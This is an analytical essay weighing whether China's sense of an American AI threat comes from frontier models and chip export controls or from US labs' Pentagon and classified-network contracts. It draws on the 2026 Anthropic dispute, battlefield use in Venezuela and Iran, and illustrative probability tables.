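# What drives Beijing's view of the American AI threat: frontier models and chip controls, or the labs' military contracts

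## The question, and what American labs supply to the Pentagon

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. All four signed contracts with the US Department of Defense in 2025. By September 2026, the Pentagon was running models from several of them on its classified networks, and American forces had used at least one of these models in a war. Critics argue that this military integration makes China feel more threatened and so speeds a military AI race.

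A common view is that the labs' military contracts add little to the worries the Chinese government already had. American models were powerful before the US military used them. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American officials and executives have also repeatedly said in public that the United States must achieve AI dominance or artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) before China does. Others argue that by working openly for the armed forces, the labs change what Beijing believes the United States intends to do with its AI.

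The dispute is about how much the military contracts add to Beijing's sense of threat. The test would be whether Beijing felt noticeably safer if the contracts vanished while the models, the chip controls and the race rhetoric stayed as they are. Nobody can run that experiment, and history is a poor substitute because the contracts grew in the same months in which the models improved fastest.

### Capability, intention and who judges them

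Threat perception is a government's judgement of how much harm another state could do to it (capability) and how likely that state is to try (intention). The two combine more like multiplication than addition, so the perceived threat is small if either is very small. France's nuclear weapons could destroy any American city, but no US administration plans around that danger because the likelihood of a French attack is close to zero.

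A stronger American model raises Beijing's estimate of American capability, whoever owns the model. Chip controls widen the expected gap in capability, and because they are a deliberate act against China, they also affect how Beijing judges American intentions. Military contracts could matter in both ways, because they help a lab's model reach military commanders sooner and are a choice that Washington and the labs made in public. How much they matter depends heavily on what Chinese officials had already assumed. An official who assumed in 2023 that the Pentagon would get any model it wanted learned little from a contract signed in 2025, while one who thought of OpenAI as a consumer software company learned more.

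"Beijing" is also shorthand for several bodies with different jobs. Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee make the final judgement, mostly based on briefings from others, and seldom comment on a particular American contract. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA has to plan for a possible war with the United States over Taiwan, so it has reason to care about American targeting software. Like any armed service, it also has a budgetary interest in describing the threat as large. The defence ministry represents the military in public and in diplomacy but commands no troops. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, deals with espionage and hacking, so a model that finds software flaws may worry it more than one that drafts battle plans. The commerce ministry handles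 the dispute over chips and runs China's own export restrictions. The foreign ministry answers journalists almost daily and has to keep negotiations in mind. Experts in universities, think tanks and military academies write more than any of these bodies but have the least say in decisions.

Each of these bodies focuses on the part of American AI within its remit, so a researcher who reads only commerce ministry statements will conclude that chips drive Beijing's view, and one who reads only PLA journals will conclude that the Pentagon does.

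### What outsiders can observe

Official statements are the easiest evidence to date and attribute, but they prove little about what Beijing fears. A spokesperson chooses words for an audience, loses nothing by denouncing an American policy, and often addresses a subject only because a reporter asked, so the number of statements partly reflects what interests reporters. Silence also proves little, since governments do not usually advertise what frightens them most.

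Expert writing gives reasons, which spokespeople rarely do, but it is written at a distance from power. Outsiders seldom know which officials read a given article, authors work within political limits, and some are arguing for money or influence. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), an English-language article from a research centre in Shanghai on how the US military deploys AI, is a fair sample. It draws on American press releases, Reuters, the Associated Press and the defence trade press, and is mostly about oversight and accountability. The article is good evidence of what a Chinese scholar could learn from open sources in June 2026, and of one way to frame it for foreign readers, but weak evidence of what the PLA's planners believe.

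Conduct (spending, procurement, retaliation) is harder to fake than statements because it requires a government to give something up. But military budgets change slowly and are partly secret, and a single act can have several motives. The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, reported that Washington had cleared roughly ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips and that Beijing was quietly steering its large platforms away from buying them to support domestic chipmakers. Either fear of depending on a hostile supplier or ordinary industrial policy could explain Beijing's response.

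### The contracts of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with OpenAI to prototype AI tools for combat and office work, according to TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk’s xAI*. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out tasks with many steps. The most the Pentagon might pay under these contracts is $800 million, or $1 billion if OpenAI's June contract was separate. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

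More detail came out only in September 2026, when *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract paperwork. The Intercept had obtained the pages, many of them heavily redacted, by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The public descriptions from 2025 were much blander.

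*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated OpenAI contract in the released files requests a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a military user's instructions. OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the language and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the file was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The clause is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but it does not reliably show that OpenAI agreed to provide one.

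### From the January strategy to the break with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy, which he presented in a speech three days later. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, summarises its aim as "America's Military AI Dominance" through an "AI-first" fighting force. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, though only Congress can change the legal name.) The six-page document is the Pentagon's third AI strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). It sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including Agent Network, which covers campaign planning and battle management. In the memo, the Department of War (2026) promised each project a single accountable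 leader and "aggressive timelines".

The strategy soon ran into conditions set by one supplier, Anthropic. It had been the first AI company to put frontier models on classified government networks, largely through Maven, the contractor Palantir's platform for combining military data for intelligence and targeting. In contract talks that winter, the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither exception would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to study Chinese forces or plan a campaign against them, so the dispute is poor evidence of restraint towards China.

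After the talks failed, the government announced on 27 February that it would treat Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk". The label lets the Pentagon restrict a supplier's technology in military contracts, and had previously been reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it had still secured limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) dates Hegseth's formal determination against Anthropic to 3 March.

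Because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue twice, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) attributes the difference to the second statute, which the majority read as requiring no malicious intent. It was therefore enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence its behaviour. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ.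 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Meanwhile, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk (reproduced in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). In the same remarks, he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as well as the two uses that most accounts list.

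An observer in Beijing could take away either that a large American lab refused a request from its own military and held to the refusal for most of a year, or that the military punished the lab and had replacements within weeks.

### Eight companies on classified networks

The replacements became formal policy on 1 May 2026. The War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies agreed to deploy their technology for "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for classified computing environments. Michael told the Wall Street Journal that the purpose was to "maintain an unfair advantage and achieve absolute decision superiority" (also quoted in TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft,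 and Nvidia*).

OpenAI confirmed that its entry on the list was the agreement it had announced about two months before, and Amazon and Microsoft had worked in classified settings for years, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). The newcomers were Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, which had not yet released a model. The terms are mostly secret. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth on 6 July, in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", and she asked for the full texts. Fudan University, relying on Reuters, says Google's April contract permits "any lawful government purpose", contains language against domestic mass surveillance and unsupervised autonomous weapons, and gives Google no veto over operations. OpenAI published principles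 in July under which its contracts exclude directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits, too, concern Americans' privacy and human control of weapons, and none bars the Pentagon from using the models against a particular country.

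The Pentagon runs a separate platform for everyday work, GenAI.mil, which launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By May, 1.3 million of its personnel had used it. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), and all three handle sensitive but unclassified material there. Official claims for the platform include "hundreds of thousands of agents", but one official told Vincent in September of being unable to build agents on it at all, and of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. A Chinese analyst who took the press releases at face value would probably overrate what most of the force can do with these tools.

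### Use in Venezuela and Iran, and the money for autonomy

The use of AI in military operations is harder to dismiss as publicity. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Six weeks later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the American military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Fudan University's summary of the reports does not specify what the model did, and the raid also involved long intelligence preparation, special forces and many aircraft.

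The evidence from the Iran war, which began at the end of February, is firmer on scale. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in May that American forces had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. Fudan University takes the figure from a Breaking Defense report of his remarks. The figure covers all of Maven, which combines sensor data, maps and workflow software with language models, so it doesn't show how many targets a lab's model helped to choose. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support the war even after the contract talks had collapsed.

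The largest sum in the record is for a different programme, the Pentagon's working group on autonomous systems. For the 2027 fiscal year the administration asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion, according to a Military Times report, cited by Fudan University, on a Senate hearing. Congress may grant much less, but the request is nearly seventy times the combined ceiling of the four lab contracts of July 2025. Much of this money would go to things that the labs do not make, and The Cipher Brief notes that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or sensors. But the autonomous systems programme and the labs' work are becoming more closely linked. At the same hearing Senator Joni Ernst worried that the Pentagon was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace its directive on autonomous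 weapons was not written for, and Michael agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating".

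## The case that capability and chip controls drive Beijing's view

Someone can accept all of this and still think the contracts add little to Beijing's worries. If the labs cancelled them, American models would remain stronger than Chinese ones, Washington could still pressure the American companies that own them, and Chinese labs would still be short of the chips they need to catch up.

No prominent writer seems to have argued that capability and chip controls, rather than the labs' military contracts, drive Beijing's view, so the case has to be pieced together from writing that is mostly about other subjects. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay against American technology policy, comes closest. It traces the danger of a conflict over AI to chip controls and to a belief, common in Washington, that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage.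 In its most alarming scenario, Beijing decides that American companies are nearing AGI with chips from Taiwan, and acts against the island when it otherwise would not have. The scenario doesn't involve military contracts. But the essay also warns that misunderstanding becomes more likely when labs collaborate closely with their governments, which supports the view that the contracts matter.

In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, describes a decade of American pressure in terms of chips, equipment, software and markets. She does not mention the labs' military contracts. She is concerned about military uses of AI, though, and calls military miscalculation the most urgent subject for US-China cooperation on AI.

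Power alone can also cause a stir. Some in China have called Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, a "reverse DeepSeek", according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). (DeepSeek is the Chinese lab whose R1 model surprised Americans in January 2025.)

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke only partly support this argument. In The Wire China in 2025, they wrote that race rhetoric had damaged the prospects for cooperation, but also that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. If those advisers still doubt it, the Taiwan scenario is much less persuasive, and the argument has to rest on what American models can already do.

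### What Beijing assumed before 2025

Beijing learns little from a contract if it already believed that the American military could use any American company's technology. A fair amount of Chinese writing expresses this belief, some of it from well before the labs signed any military contracts.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and research into military work, and Chinese writers have long applied the term to the United States as well. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, found in a 2019 Strategy Bridge article, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, that Chinese military researchers routinely wrote about American fusion. Chinese colleagues often claimed not to understand why Washington worried about a policy that resembled its own. Chinese researchers had studied the American system closely, and a 1990s report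 by the US Congress's technology office on combining civilian and military industry still had readers in Beijing. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) reported that Chinese leaders and experts saw the United States as the country with the "highest level" of fusion.

Chinese defence writers also thought that the American military was ahead in using AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers worried that the PLA lagged in developing and fielding the technology. They were writing years before a frontier lab signed a Pentagon contract.

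Chinese officials have said similar things in public. In December 2020 the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said American military-civil fusion began before the First World War, according to Xinhua's *China slams US remarks against military-civilian integration policy* (2020). Another ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, said in February 2024 that many large American multinationals "are military-civilian fusions" (HKFP's *Beijing warns Washington that tech restrictions will come back to bite them* (2024)).

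By then Chinese commentators were writing about the labs themselves. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military uses from its published policy. In *警惕!美军动向* ("Beware! Moves by the US military"), Zhao and Ren wrote in the Chinese-language Global Times that the change was the tip of an iceberg. They pointed to a Pentagon task force on generative AI and to executives from Apple, Google and Lyft who had taken defence posts. In March 2025, three months before OpenAI's first Pentagon contract, Zhao Minghao's *Silicon soldiers of fortune* (2025) described a "tech-security complex" in which government and corporate power were merging faster and faster.

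Later Chinese commentary often treats the contracts as continuing an old pattern. Shi (2025), in *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'*, calls Silicon Valley's military turn a return to its roots, since Pentagon money helped to create the internet and GPS. Shi teaches at a Communist Party school for officials in Zhejiang province, so the essay is a reasonable guide to what local cadres might hear. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, many Chinese commentators concluded from the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic that a company may choose whether to join a defence programme but cannot dictate how the military uses the product.

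Chinese officials may also assume that Washington would compel American labs to help in a crisis. American policymakers often warn that China's National Intelligence Law lets the state compel help from Chinese companies, and someone who has spent a career in that system could easily suppose that Washington has equivalent powers. American writers have begun to discuss the possibility too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers what would lead a government to decide that a lab is too important to stay in private hands. If Beijing expects Washington to take what it needs from the labs once a war over Taiwan begins, it matters little which of them signed military contracts in 2025.

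The official statements are the weakest part of this evidence. Hua was answering American attacks on China's own fusion policy, and her example of a fused company was Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer. Wang was answering a Pentagon blacklist that had just grown to include one of China's largest chipmakers. In both cases the obvious reply was that the United States does the same thing, whatever the ministry officials believed.

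The expert writing is better evidence, because its writers were looking for lessons for China. But they mostly admired how well the United States turned civilian research to military use, which is different from believing that the Pentagon could commandeer any product. They also knew that American companies could refuse. Kania listed that freedom as a difference between the two systems, and Zhao and Ren reminded readers of the thousands of Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. A well-informed Chinese analyst in early 2025 would probably have thought military access to a given lab's model likely but not certain.

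### Contract sums and AI investment

The contracts are also tiny compared with the industry's spending. JPMorganChase's researchers estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. The four labs' awards that year were worth at most $1 billion together, or about 0.2% of that total. *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot* (Zhang, 2025) describes the company's deal as a one-year contract, and its value equals about 0.04% of the total.

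The investment gap between the two countries may worry Beijing more. Cai cites an estimate from Stanford University's AI Index that private AI investment in the United States was about 23 times China's in 2025, but she adds that the figure overstates the gap because it leaves out Chinese state funds. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, plans to spend just over $53 billion over three years. American firms together spent that much in about six weeks of 2025.

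The labs' contracts don't stand out among defence deals either, and the frontier labs would rank well down a list of American military AI suppliers ordered by contract value. According to Shi, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, the Defense Innovation Unit, had awarded about $1.2 billion to more than 320 start-ups by September 2022, more than the four labs could earn under their 2025 awards. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that the data company Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022.

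These comparisons show that the Pentagon does not finance frontier AI. The labs would have built much the same models without its contracts, so the contracts do little to raise American capability. But the price of a contract doesn't measure how much the military gains from it. Copying software costs very little, so a $200 million contract can give commanders the use of a model that cost far more to develop. A lab that gave the Pentagon its model for free could still pose a threat.

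Military spending on AI is also growing, though most of it does not go to the labs. Fudan University reports that the administration requested $55 billion for autonomous systems. That equals about 11% of what American firms spent on AI in 2025. If Congress grants close to that sum, the military's share will be much harder to dismiss as negligible.

### What chip controls cost China

Chip controls hurt China at once, because a Chinese lab that cannot buy enough chips has to train smaller models, wait longer or pay more. A contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon would harm China only later, if the United States used the model in a war or a cyberattack.

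Supporters of the controls say openly that the purpose is to slow China's AI development. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, writes that well-designed controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and field frontier AI (2025). Cai says much the same from the other side. She says the first Trump administration targeted particular companies, while the Biden administration looked for control points along the whole chain that produces a frontier model: chip design, manufacturing, software tools, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) and training. She calls advanced chips China's most conspicuous bottleneck.

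China's worst shortage is in chipmaking machinery. It cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. According to JPMorganChase, Chinese chipmakers get by with older equipment and more steps, which raises costs and lowers output. The bank expects no Chinese supplier of such machines to compete seriously with ASML, the Dutch leader, for at least a decade.

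It is less clear how much this will matter for frontier AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that, if current trends continue, training a single frontier model by 2030 will take millions of AI chips. But it also points out that China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to keep up, even if the United States has more in total, and that China could already match training runs of about 100,000 chips. Cai thinks the controls have failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier, and cites Kimi K3, a Chinese model that drew intense attention in the United States when it was released in 2026.

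The controls are also evidence of American intentions. FDD wants them to keep American technology away from "high-risk users" such as the PLA, and the Cairo Review essay notes that Washington has justified them by pointing to military-civil fusion and weapons modelling. From October 2022, Beijing could therefore infer from the regulations that Washington regarded advanced AI as a military matter and meant to hold China back in it. Chinese officials who drew that conclusion did not need Hegseth's strategy to learn that the United States wanted military superiority through AI.

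This seems to me the most persuasive part of the case, but cost and threat are different things.

A government could resent the chip controls more and still fear the contracts more, because only the contracts give models to people who plan wars. And if Beijing's low expectations of Washington make the contracts less of a shock, they make the chip controls less of a shock too. FDD points out that Beijing has been investing heavily in its own chip industry since 2014, eight years before the controls.

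### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that Beijing's perceived threat is American AI capability, multiplied by the chance that the US military has access to it, multiplied by the chance that Washington would use it against China. Capability starts at 10, the chance of access at 0.9 and the chance of hostile use at 0.5.

| Invented case | Capability | Military access | Hostile use | Threat | Change |
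| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | |
| A contract makes access certain | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | +11% |
| Capability doubles | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.0 | +100% |

The contract can add little to the perceived threat by increasing access, because access is a probability and cannot rise above 1. If Beijing already puts it at 0.9, a contract can raise the threat by at most 11% this way. Capability has no such ceiling and can double again next year. If capability means America's lead over China, chip controls also increase it by holding China back.

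The result depends heavily on the starting chance of access. If Beijing had put it at 0.5, the same contract would have doubled the threat, just as doubling capability does. Doubling is also an arbitrary choice, since capability has no natural unit. An 11% increase in capability would have added no more to the threat than the contract did.

The example also assumes that the chance of hostile use stays at 0.5, which is the main assumption disputed by people who think the contracts matter.

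### Assuming access and knowing about use

Even setting intentions aside, the 0.9 figure obscures the difference between believing that the Pentagon could get a lab's model and knowing that it runs one, in which commands, for which tasks and under what limits. The Chinese evidence is much stronger for the belief than for the knowledge.

Zhao and Ren wrote in 2024 that the US military disclosed little about which projects used large language models. They also quoted the head of the Pentagon's task force, who said that much remained unknown about how the military would eventually deploy generative AI at scale. Three years earlier, the Global Times had reported that China could ask American companies to disclose their military connections (Global Times' *China opposes US’ insidious attack on civilian-military integration*). That may have been more a threat than a request for information, but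 it suggests Beijing did not think it already knew what those connections were.

Splitting access into availability and use changes the arithmetic. If the chance that the military can get the model stays at the invented 0.9, and we guess that it uses the model in 40% of the work where it would matter, the threat is 10 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.8. If contracts and news from the battlefield then persuade Beijing that availability is certain and use is 60%, the threat rises to 3.0, an increase of 67%. Most of that increase comes from the higher estimate of use, which alone would add 50%.

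A contract, however, confirms that the military may use a model but reveals little about how it does. Fudan University's article explains that a model can enter a military system through a plug-in or as one component of a larger program, without anyone buying it as a weapon. Confidentiality clauses may then stop the company from saying how the military deploys the model or whether anyone has adjusted its safety filters. Reports from Venezuela and Iran told Beijing more about actual use, though they too left out most of what a military planner would want to know.

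Beijing's complaints don't show how much of this was news to it. In March 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Pentagon talks with AI companies on automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao Ning replied that the United States had been preparing attacks on Chinese infrastructure since before the development of AI, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks as continuing an older threat. But she also said that Washington's demand that tech companies serve military targets had a "grave global impact", and that China had raised its concern through several channels.

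The contracts may have changed nothing for a PLA planner who always prepares for the worst, because such a planner already assumed that American forces would use the best models everywhere. But a planner who has to estimate how quickly an American strike would follow detection, or decide which headquarters to deceive, needs to know which systems run where. Even the Pentagon's bare list of eight companies in May 2026 was useful for that.

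## The case that military contracts change how Beijing reads American intentions

People who think the contracts matter argue that Beijing judges how Washington intends to use AI partly by who receives the models, on what terms and for which tasks. If so, a contract can raise Beijing's estimate of both the chance that the US military will have access to the models and the chance that it will use them against China.

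The clearest statement of this idea came from Hickey (2024), who wrote *The GPT Dilemma* while working at OpenAI, less than a year before the company's first Pentagon contract. He argued that a company's choice of partners, "such as the Department of Defense", affects how others perceive its intent. He was building on work by the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe.

Critics of military AI support parts of the case for other reasons. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, are mainly worried about civilian deaths and personal data, but they also warn that using commercial models to find and track targets could contribute to military escalation. Zhang Aoran, the Chinese expert who wrote the Fudan University article on American deployments, thinks the classified-network deals mark a structural change in how the US military acquires AI. None of these writers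 tries to measure how much a contract changes opinion in Beijing.

### A general model is ambiguous until someone declares its use

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* classifies technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how deeply both the armed forces and the civilian economy rely on them. For some technologies, the two uses are very hard to tell apart. One example, from War on the Rocks, is a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A frontier model poses the same problem, since one that handles customer complaints can also analyse intelligence.

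Beijing cannot tell from an American lab's model alone whether American forces will use it. A Pentagon contract with the lab removes much of that doubt. Chinese analysts can then treat each improvement in the lab's commercial product as a likely improvement in what American commanders have.

Older weapons let a government reassure one rival while it prepared against another. Hickey cites Aegis, an American missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles. Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would have done little against Russian missiles, so Washington could credibly say it was aimed at Iran. The Pentagon has no comparable way to show that a language model on its networks is meant for use against Iran and not China.

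Hickey's argument also gives some reason to think open contracts could calm Beijing. He sees ambiguity as the main danger and recommends clear rules on military deployment, so an announced contract with published limits might worry Beijing less than a secret one. Some Chinese observers already saw little ambiguity. According to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, by treating the company's capabilities as an extension of the American state's.

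### What the buyer refuses to accept

Hegseth's January 2026 memo gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. According to R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, it also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One explains that AI then has to meet only the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a stricter one for AI. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

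A buyer that rejects a limit in a contract wants at least the option of doing what the limit forbids. Beijing can therefore learn something about American intentions from the rejected terms that it could not learn from the model's abilities.

The Pentagon also gave up Anthropic, whose models were already on its classified networks, to hold its position. Actions that require a sacrifice from the sender are more believable than speeches, which is the idea behind what CSET and others call costly signals. CSET adds that some signals are unintentional, so Beijing could draw a lesson from the break with Anthropic even though Washington was not addressing China.

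Zhang Aoran also argues that by hiring several suppliers, the military weakens each one's power to enforce its own rules. A Chinese official who had hoped that the labs' scruples would slow the Pentagon down now has less reason to. One Chinese commentator in the Atlantic Council survey wrote that the Anthropic dispute had stripped away the veil of "technology neutrality".

But a military that wants to keep its options open may have no plan to attack China. Even a force meant only for defense would object to a supplier that could withhold software in the middle of a war. Zhang Aoran concedes that company restrictions could leave forces without their tools during critical missions. Beijing could also see that the Pentagon does not always get its way. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reports that a federal court blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in late March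 2026. The Atlantic Council warns that Beijing benefits from making American military AI look chaotic and dangerous to Chinese audiences, so the commentary may overstate how alarmed its writers are.

### From release to the battlefield

A new model is of little use to a commander until someone has cleared it for a secure network, connected it to military data, built it into the software that staff use and tested it. The military has to do most of this work only once, because later models can often use the same connections.

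Hickey describes this as a conversion rate, meaning how much military capability improves when civilian models improve by a given percentage. In 2024 he thought the rate was low because the models were too unreliable for many military tasks and the armed forces would need to test them and retrain people.

Hegseth's strategy is meant to raise the conversion rate. In the memo, the Department of War told the services to deliver up-to-date catalogues of their data within 30 days, so that developers could find and use the data. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Zhang Aoran describes the result as an enduring system that the military can keep upgrading, in place of its earlier separate projects for tasks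 such as image recognition.

The faster American forces field a new model, the less warning the PLA has. Chinese officers could study the commercial version and prepare for it if fielding took three years, but they would have little time to do either if it took three months.

The evidence on actual speed is mixed. Maven moved off Anthropic's models within months in 2026, which suggests that the Pentagon can switch models fairly quickly. But access to a model doesn't guarantee useful software, as the official who could not build agents on GenAI.mil found.

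I think this is the most important of the mechanisms because it combines the contracts and the models into one threat. A stronger model is more worrying when the armed forces can adopt it quickly, so some of the alarm that follows a model release may be due to a contract signed the year before.

### An argument for the PLA's budget

The PLA competes for money with civilian priorities, and its services compete with one another. An officer who wants more spending on AI has to persuade people who are not specialists, and may be unable to show them secret intelligence. American press releases are much easier to share. In *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the Pentagon promised to make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force", which the officer could quote with little need to exaggerate.

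This is plausible, but the support for it is indirect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes similar behaviour in the United States, comparing the technology industry's lobbying to past cases of interest groups exaggerating foreign threats. It does not apply the argument to the PLA, whose budget debates are secret.

The mechanism also affects military spending more than belief. An officer could cite the contracts to win funding without fearing the United States any more than before. China would then arm faster even though its leaders' view of American intentions had barely changed.

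### When an action reveals intention

An action is evidence of hostile intent only if a less hostile state would be less likely to take it. Every army buys boots, so buying them is not evidence that a war is coming.

International relations scholars often use a state's "type" to mean characteristics that other states cannot observe directly. For Patell and Guest, the relevant characteristic is how much the United States would want to exploit an overwhelming AI advantage against its rivals. Suppose, for simplicity, that Beijing thinks the United States is equally likely to be a country that would use AI against China or one that would not. When Beijing sees an American action, it should ask how probable that action would be in each case. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how far its belief should move.

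The numbers below are invented, but they show why the kind of contract matters.

| Action | Chance if hostile | Chance if less hostile | Ratio | Belief in hostility, starting at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying office software | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Putting models on classified networks | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Using models in targeting | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

Office software is almost as routine a military purchase as boots. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil for tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*), and almost any organisation of that size would want the same.

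Deployment on classified networks is more informative about American intentions. The Pentagon said this deployment would "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", according to a statement quoted in Warren's letter to Hegseth. A purely defensive military might want this too, but it would also have a reason to hold back. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models give adversaries new ways to attack the systems that use them, and that the models may need to be kept separate from those systems. By going ahead, Washington showed that it gave the military benefit more weight than that risk.

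Using AI in targeting is the most informative of these actions because it involves killing people, not just preparing to. But Beijing probably learned more about American intentions from the decision to go to war with Iran than from the software used to fight it. China is also a much more dangerous opponent than Iran, with nuclear weapons that can reach American cities, so Washington's willingness to use AI against Iran is limited evidence that it would do the same against China.

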